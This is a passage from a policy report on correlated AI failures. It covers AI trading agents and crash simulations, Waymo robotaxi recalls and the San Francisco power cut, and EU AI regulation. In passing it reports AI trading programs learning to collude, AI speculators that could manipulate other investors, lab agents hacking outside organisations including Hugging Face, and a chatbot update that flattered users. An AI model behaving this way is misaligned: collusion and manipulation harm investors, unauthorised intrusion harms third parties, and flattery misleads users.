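Supplier concentration mattered much more when an AI model was wrong. Kohli simulated a model misreading the news as pessimistic for five days, as might happen with a corrupted data feed. The index fell by up to 1.05% when the error affected only a supplier with 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it affected only a supplier with 10%.

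When the error reached every supplier's agents, the index fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, whether there was one dominant supplier or ten equal ones. Having many suppliers therefore protects against a fault in one model, but not against a false report that every model treats as true.

#### Remedies

Kohli compared a market with each remedy to an otherwise identical market without it. The table shows how each remedy changed the size of the falls that agents caused in the worst 1% of cases.

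| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI suppliers | 0% |
| More personalised views | +6% |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' daily trading once their orders become large | −35% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | −52% |
| The last three remedies together | −63% |

Random noise failed because it made agents trade far more, which cost clients more than 2 percentage points a year. The combination of remedies had no measurable cost to clients and reduced the falls by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. It also cut the fall caused by misinformation at all suppliers from 1.22% to 0.64%.

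The best remedy for volatility targets was to vary the settings across agents, because otherwise every agent reacts to the same rise in volatility. Slower trading worked best for drawdown controls, which cause large sales all at once.

The simulation compares remedies more reliably than it predicts the size of any crash. Its agents follow equations and are not LLMs, so they can't misread a report in unexpected ways. The simulation also leaves out professional investors who might buy when agents push prices too low, or might sell first if they expected the agents to sell.

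### Collusion between trading algorithms

Trading agents could also harm other investors by holding back from competing with each other. Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, using simulated speculators that had private information about an asset's value. A large order from one speculator moves the price towards the true value and leaves less profit for the others, so all the speculators earn more if each trades cautiously.

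The speculators in the simulation were reinforcement learning programs. Like the simulated sellers that learned to keep their prices high, they learned to collude without communicating. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways this happened. In some markets, the programs punished each other as those sellers did. If the price suggested that one of them had traded too heavily, the others also traded heavily for a while. This works only if random trading by other investors doesn't hide what each speculator is doing.

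The second way required no strategy. A program that loses money on a bold trade through bad luck may stop making bold trades, even though such trades would be profitable on average. If all the programs learn in the same flawed way, they all become too cautious and their profits rise. The researchers called this "artificial stupidity". This correlated error benefits the programs that make it, so their owners would have little reason to correct it.

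Both kinds of collusion made prices less accurate and reduced liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. The simulation had only a few speculators, though, and in a real market a new competitor could trade more aggressively and take some of the colluding speculators' profit.

More recent research by Dou and Goldstein concerns AI speculators that plan ahead. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Economists have known since at least 1990 that such investors can make it profitable to push a price away from its true value. Suppose a share is worth $100 and speculators buy until it costs $104. Positive-feedback investors then push the price to $110, and the speculators sell to them before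 it falls back. An agent that considers only its next trade has no reason to start such a scheme, because the first purchases earn nothing by themselves.

### Current use and the Bank of England's position

Few financial firms seem to give AI agents much freedom. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, published a survey of financial firms in October 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of firms, had conditional autonomy at 22%, and had broad autonomy at only 2%. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so they don't show how much trading AI agents do.

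In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents reacted similarly to the same events, they could make prices more volatile in a crisis. She thought it unrealistic for a person to supervise every action an agent takes, and said that more sophisticated rules might be needed. Reuters reporter Seers (2026) called this a possible change of approach, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were sufficient.

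Breeden also asked, as a question for research, whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models cause a crash. Another idea was to build public goals, such as market stability, into agents' objectives. The Bank is testing what makes agents herd in Project Logos, a simulated market that it runs with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank.

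A market-wide stop can give people time to find out what is wrong, as the five-second pause did in 2010. It can also make matters worse if investors rush to sell before it starts. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it closed the market early on two of its first four days. A switch that stopped only AI agents would let everyone else keep trading, but it could remove buyers as well as sellers. Kohli's cap on agents' daily trading is a milder option, although the tightest version applied on more than half of days when used alone.

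The Bank's officials have become more concerned. In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By 11 November 2026, he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

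The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) met eight days after Hall's speech. The *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) notes that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups. The committee expected the risk of agents acting against their developers' and users' intentions to increase as they took on more complex tasks with less human involvement. It called for strong access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing. Business Quarter reports that the committee considered agents still limited in their use in systemically important financial functions. The committee also warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one worked as intended.

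The same record contains evidence that automatic selling still deepens market falls, with or without AI agents. In South Korea, leveraged exchange-traded funds, which borrow to multiply investors' gains and losses, had recently amplified falls in share prices. Such a fund might have $100 million from investors, borrow another $100 million, and hold $200 million of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth $180 million and the investors' stake is worth $80 million. To restore the two-to-one ratio, the fund has to sell $20 million of shares while prices are falling. The committee also found that some hedge funds had made a fall in AI companies' shares worse by selling to reduce their debts. Both cases had little effect on other markets.

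### The case for AI trading

AI trading agents might make prices more accurate and markets more liquid. An LLM can read thousands of company reports that few people have time for, and trades based on those reports would bring prices closer to what the companies are worth. Agents could also keep buying when people panic.

Earlier automation gives some support for this view. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's 2003 automation of price quotes, which was introduced for some shares before others. They found that automated trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large companies' shares, which makes trading cheaper. But as the flash crash showed, the liquidity that programs provide on ordinary days can disappear when investors most need it.

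LLMs may follow the crowd less than people do. In 2025, Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, ran a classic experiment on LLMs in which each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. The LLMs relied on their own clues more than human participants had, although instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd. The result may not apply to a market where many agents use the same model to read the same news, because their clues would be nearly identical. LLMs also have biases. Kohli cites research in which their forecasts extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts did.

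Records of real trades could settle much of this disagreement if they showed which orders came from AI agents and which models the agents used. Regulators could then measure how similar the agents' orders are, both on ordinary days and during sharp falls. They could also check whether prices soon recover after the agents sell, as they should if the agents sold because of a shared mistake rather than bad news. To separate the agents' effect from other causes, researchers could compare shares or markets where agents arrived at different times, as Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld did.

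Some of these data would be fairly easy to collect. In Kohli's simulations, a measure based on agents' total buying and selling predicted later market-wide falls much better than the concentration of AI suppliers did. Firms could contribute encrypted totals without revealing any client's trades. In March 2027, UK regulators will start collecting more information about firms' important outside suppliers. This could show how many firms depend on the same AI model, but not whether their agents sell at the same time.

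## Navigation apps and robotaxis on public roads

A navigation app affects traffic only when drivers follow its directions. A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software instead of a person, so a software mistake can block a street without anyone having chosen to follow it.

### How navigation apps estimate travel times

Google Maps and Waze, both owned by Google, get much of their live traffic data from users' phones. Each phone repeatedly reports its position, and Google's software matches the positions to stretches of road and calculates how fast the phone is moving. If many phones on one stretch are moving slowly, there is probably a traffic jam.

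A driver who leaves now may not reach the far end of the route for half an hour, so the app combines current speeds with records of how traffic on each road usually changes during the day. In 2021, Derrow-Pinion and colleagues described the neural network that Google Maps uses to predict travel times. It treats roads as a web of connected segments, so a jam on one segment can change the predicted time on the next. In cities such as Sydney, it reduced the number of seriously wrong arrival estimates by more than 40%. The app adds up the predicted segment times for each of several routes and usually recommends the fastest.

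The data can mislead because they track phones rather than road conditions. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a cart of 99 phones slowly through Berlin, and Google Maps showed nearly empty streets as jammed. A road may also be empty because it is dangerous. During the Los Angeles wildfires of December 2017, police asked drivers to avoid navigation apps, which were directing people to empty streets in neighbourhoods that were on fire. In June 2019, Google Maps suggested a detour around a crash near Denver's airport, and about 100 cars got stuck on a muddy dirt road. Some drivers probably took the cars ahead as a sign that the route was good, although the people in those cars were following the same advice.

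### A shortcut that fills up

Even an app with perfect data can make traffic worse. The economist Arthur Pigou described the basic problem in 1920. Suppose that 1,000 people drive between two towns every morning. The main road always takes 60 minutes. The shortcut takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it. If a share s follows the app onto the shortcut, the average journey takes:

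(1 − s) × 60 + s × 60s = 60(1 − s + s²) minutes

| Share on the shortcut | Time on the shortcut | Time on the main road | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 minutes | 60 minutes | 50.4 minutes |
| 50% | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 80% | 48 minutes | 60 minutes | 50.4 minutes |
| 100% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

The average journey is shortest when half of the drivers take the shortcut. At that point, a driver who switches from the main road saves about 30 minutes but adds 0.06 minutes to the journey of each of the 500 people already on the shortcut, a total of 30 minutes. After that, each switch adds more time to the others' journeys than it saves the driver who makes it. But the shortcut remains the faster route until everybody is on it, so an app that gives each user the fastest route will keep sending people there until the average is back to 60 minutes.

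An app could keep the average at 45 minutes by sending only half of the drivers to the shortcut. The other half would then take twice as long, and might switch to a different app. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that letting everyone take their own fastest route makes the average journey at most a third longer than under the best possible arrangement, if travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. Pigou's example reaches that limit, with an average of 60 minutes instead of 45.

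The app's forecast is also a performative prediction, because drivers who act on it change the travel time. When 20% of drivers are on the shortcut, the app correctly shows 12 minutes, but if everyone else then switches to the shortcut at once, the journey takes 60 minutes. Real apps update their forecasts constantly and would detect the jam, but they could then send too many drivers back to the main road.

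Real main roads also get faster when some cars leave them, which makes diversion more useful than it is in the example. In 2021, Google researchers simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that live directions saved Google Maps users 6.5% of their travel time on average, and that users whom the app rerouted saved 19.5%. These estimates come from the company that makes the app, and they don't include the effect on people who live beside the new routes.

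### Diverted traffic and the response of towns

In the example, the average is best when 500 cars a morning take the shortcut, which may be a residential street. In 2016, the Washington Post reported that traffic on one such street in Takoma Park, Maryland, had jumped by several hundred cars an hour. Timothy Connor, who lived there, could hear Waze's directions through open car windows. He sent the app false reports of problems on the street for two weeks, until it locked him out.

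A count like this can show that traffic rose, but not how much of the increase the app caused, since some drivers would have found the street by themselves. A good test would withhold the shortcut from a random selection of users, or on random days, and count the cars. A town can't run this test, but the companies easily could because they control the recommendations.

In January 2018, Leonia, New Jersey, which lies beside the approach to the George Washington Bridge into New York, began barring non-residents from about 60 of its streets at rush hour, with a fine of $200. A closure like this can work mainly through navigation apps, which stop recommending a street once the company marks it as closed on its map. A judge struck down Leonia's rules later that year because the state's transport department had not approved them. Los Angeles took a milder step, making part of the very steep Baxter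 Street one-way after residents complained about drivers using apps. These measures protect one street or town but may move the traffic to the next.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. Its fleet has grown quickly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 2025) covered 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be its whole fleet, in November 2026.

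By the end of June 2026, these cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
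| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The improvement was largest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. It was smaller for rear-end crashes (88 compared with 169).

The human rates come from police reports and estimates of total miles driven in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68) and the reduction would be about 74%, so the adjustment accounts for only part of the reduction.

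Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. The latest, which covered 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion but found a smaller reduction. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Its overall crash rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 76% lower in Phoenix, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Only 64 driverless crashes met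 the standard, and deciding which crashes a person would have reported takes judgment.

Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. This is the right comparison for estimating Waymo's effect on overall road safety, but it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive taxi driver. Waymo has also driven too few miles for a useful comparison of deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die in US traffic per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's total distance.

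Waymo's crash rates leave out freeways, where its cars have recently had serious problems. They also include only crashes in which the Waymo car hit something or something hit it, so a stalled robotaxi that delays an ambulance doesn't affect them.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

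Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. The first lights failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the requests rose far above their usual level and response times grew. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

A queue can back up suddenly like this when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Waymo has not published its staffing figures, but suppose its remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. While 10 arrive each minute, cars barely wait. If 30 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. The stopped cars also worsen congestion, which can lead to more requests.

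Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops in which a car waited for at least two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as other drivers' behaviour. Waymo did not say how many different cars stalled. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this appears to be the number of stops, since it is far more than the 829 cars in the area.

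People had to retrieve a Waymo car at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and hindering firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Better driving software alone would not have removed the cars' shared dependence on a limited number of remote workers. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that the industry's standard for automated driving needs a minimum requirement for the condition in which a car may come to rest. A car that pulls over to wait for help is much less of a problem than one that stops in the middle of an intersection.

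### The school-bus recall

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove past it too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were in the way of a bus or other priority vehicle. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could treat a correctly stopped car as blocking the bus and make it drive on. The first known case was on 22 September, within about a week of the release. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

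NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after one such incident. It reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already, because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week. This inference is stronger for cars that share software than for human drivers, because one person's illegal pass is little evidence of what other drivers will do.

Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall, but violations continued. The Austin school district had recorded 19 by late November, according to an email from an NHTSA official (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), and 23 by January, according to Education Week (2026).

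One of the January cases had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were on. The worker answered "No", so the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

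In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the update had solved the problem. Most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### Floodwater and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit and slowed down, but still drove into it. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that this restriction reached all 3,791 affected vehicles that day, while a permanent fix was still in development.

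Roadworks have been harder to handle. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. These errors were correlated because every car applied the same flawed priorities to a similar scene. Waymo took its cars off freeways, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and finished updating them on 29 June.

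The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers reports eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets. The company had already halted freeway rides in California once that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

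Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November, one over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and one because they did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). A software update had already fixed the second fault. For closed lanes, the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways, which limits the harm but does not fully solve the problem.

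### Average risk and simultaneous failures

When cars share software, a correction can reach all of them, just as a fault can. Fining a human driver for illegally passing a school bus may change that driver's behaviour but has little effect on anyone else. Waymo, which owns its cars, can update all of them within days and restrict where they drive within hours. But a quick update helps only if the engineers have found the right cause, and the school-bus and roadworks updates did not end the violations.

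Waymo's safety record can be used to estimate how bad a rare failure would have to be to outweigh the everyday benefit. Waymo estimates that at 4 million miles a week, its cars prevent about one crash with serious injuries every eight days, or about 46 a year. A fleet-wide failure once a decade would have to cause about 460 such crashes to cancel that benefit, or about one for every ten cars in the present fleet. If Waymo's estimate is twice the true benefit, 230 crashes would be enough. No failure so far has come close to either number.

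On this evidence, replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars on city streets reduces injuries, even after allowing for simultaneous failures. But the calculation leaves out harm from the cars blocking ambulances and fire engines, which nobody has measured well. It also assumes that conditions won't change as the fleet grows. Ten times as many cars would prevent roughly ten times as many crashes, but in a power cut they could cause more than ten times the delay, because traffic slows sharply once roads are nearly full.

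A city can get the lower crash rate without accepting this risk. Waymo can release updates to a few cars first, employ more remote staff for emergencies, and program its cars to wait at the side of the road. Since the power cut, it has added an alert for sudden increases in cars' requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. Neither measure would necessarily help in an earthquake, which could also damage roads and mobile networks. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

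### Regulators, data and emergency access

In California, the DMV decides where driverless cars may operate, the CPUC licenses the passenger service, and NHTSA oversees vehicle safety nationally. Cities deal with cars that stall but have little authority over them. In 2023, San Francisco asked the CPUC to reconsider a permit that let Waymo run a commercial service without a limit on fleet size or a requirement to report how often its cars obstructed streets.

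The same dispute continued after the power cut. At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). It released the number of stops three weeks later but still claimed that such data are confidential. It also told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules.

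City supervisors held their own hearing in March. Waymo apologised for the disruption and agreed that the city relied too much on police and firefighters to move the company's cars. City officials complained that Waymo had been slow to respond to the emergency services, in one case taking almost an hour. Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars there were for each remote worker. Without these figures, the city can't work out how large a surge the service could handle.

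From July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, lets emergency services send a robotaxi company an electronic message that marks out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. This would help at the scene of a fire, but a car that is waiting for an answer from a remote worker may not be able to leave.

School districts have less power. Those in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children travelled to and from school, and Austin had to repeat its request after the December recall. State regulators have allowed the service to expand and have also restricted it. In August 2026, the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, three months before the DMV's freeway ban.

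Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could not calculate a crash rate for any other robotaxi company. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the current reporting system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion of robotaxis.

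## European Union rules tied to reach, computing power and manipulation

Most of the rules described so far each cover a single industry, such as housing or road transport. Two European Union (EU) laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act, can apply to influential AI systems in many fields. Their main duties depend on how many people use a service, how much computing power went into training a model, or whether a system manipulates people, rather than on a direct measure of the system's influence.

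These triggers cover different parts of the estimate that multiplies reach, uptake and the change each use produces. User counts measure reach, the ban on manipulation concerns the change in each person, and computing power is a rough guide to what a model can do. None of the triggers measures uptake, so a service is treated the same whether people follow its answers or ignore them.

The rules take effect in stages. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. By March, only eight of the 27 member states had named a contact point for supervision, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

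| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's original bans, including the ban on manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
| January 2027 | The DSA's strictest duties for ChatGPT |
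| 2 December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk systems, including those meant to influence votes (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products (originally August 2027) |

### The threshold of 45 million users

The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Each year, these services must assess the systemic risks (risks to society as a whole) that their design and algorithms create, and take steps to reduce them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public security, fundamental rights, minors and users' physical and mental well-being. Wrong information about voting could therefore matter under these rules, unlike a wrong concert date. The services must also pay for independent audits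 and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Google Search has had these duties since 2023, which gives researchers a way to study AI Overviews. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using its right to data to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites.

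On 31 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It was the first chatbot designated under the act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

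This trigger lags when a service grows fast. OpenAI reported about 41 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to March 2025, just below the threshold. By October 2025 it had disclosed 120.4 million, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). For the six months to March 2026, the figure was 159.1 million. The duties will begin about 15 months after OpenAI disclosed a figure more than twice the threshold.

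It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can do this, but it can also answer from its training without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that the decision does not appear to separate these functions. They expect the duties to apply to search and consider the status of ordinary chat an open question. The Commission can designate only part of a service. Its designation of Snapchat, for example, covered the social network but not the messaging service. However, OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which may include ordinary chat.

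Suppose two people ask ChatGPT for the voter registration deadline, and both get the same wrong date. If ChatGPT searched the web for just one of them, only that answer would clearly fall under the DSA, although both people could miss the election.

In January 2026, the Commission used the law to open a formal investigation into X over its built-in chatbot, Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). X had passed the user threshold years earlier, so the Commission did not have to designate Grok first.

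### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The AI Act sets a computing-power threshold for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). The act classes such models as posing systemic risk, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception.

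The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact match those of the largest ones. Annex XIII of the act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model)
- the size or quality of the training data
- the computing power used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- test results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
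- its reach among businesses
- its number of registered end users

The act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reach is only one criterion for the systemic-risk class, so passing 10,000 doesn't automatically put a model in it.

Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models from cyberattacks. Under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, they must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

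Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order changes. It can also have a model taken off the market or fine its developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only when discussions aren't enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's first formal requests, sent on 24 August. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

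The first difficult enforcement case involves AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that, by late November, the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

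Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the act applies to models used only internally. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but it also tells developers to assess risks from a model's development. If the exemption takes precedence, a company could avoid many of the act's duties by keeping its most powerful model for internal use.

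The reporting system may also have gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, whatever their size. The ban covers systems that use subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The aim or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities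 due to people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely user that it will suffer unless they pay €10 for an upgrade. This is a manipulative technique and may well change the user's decision, but a court could find that losing €10 is not significant harm. If the chatbot used the same trick to obtain the user's savings, the ban would probably apply. A chatbot that changes someone's vote with accurate facts and fair arguments doesn't break the ban, however persuasive it is.

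According to the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for example by exploiting human ratings during training, even though the word "purposefully" seems to exclude accidents. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The bans on sexual images that took effect on 2 December 2026 offer a different model. Under the European Union's amendments, a developer breaks them by selling a system intended to make such images, or one that lacks adequate safeguards if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A similar test for manipulation would spare regulators from proving what each user would otherwise have decided. But it would be harder to apply, because an inspector can recognise a banned image by looking at it, whereas the effect of a message depends on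 who reads it.

Developers can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with systemic-risk models must assess four risks in particular: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The European Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed, though Meta refused.

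### Application to three difficult cases

#### A small model trained to persuade

In the UK experiments on political persuasion, extra training made a small version of Meta's Llama about as persuasive as a much larger model. The small model has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A standard approximation puts the computing power at six operations per parameter per token:

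6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

This is about 7% of the threshold. A campaign that adapted the model would not usually take on the original developer's duties either, because under the Commission's guidelines those generally transfer only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original computing power. A chatbot that talks to a million voters also has far fewer than 45 million users, and Article 5 doesn't cover honest persuasion.

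The AI Act's high-risk rules fit this case better, because they cover systems intended to influence how people vote. But they won't apply until December 2027. Even then, a private campaign's system already on the market will be exempt unless its design changes significantly.

#### A popular assistant that makes mistakes

In April 2025, when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, the ban on manipulation was in force, but regulators could not yet fine companies for breaking it. The duties for systemic-risk models began that August, and ChatGPT's duties under the DSA are about to start.

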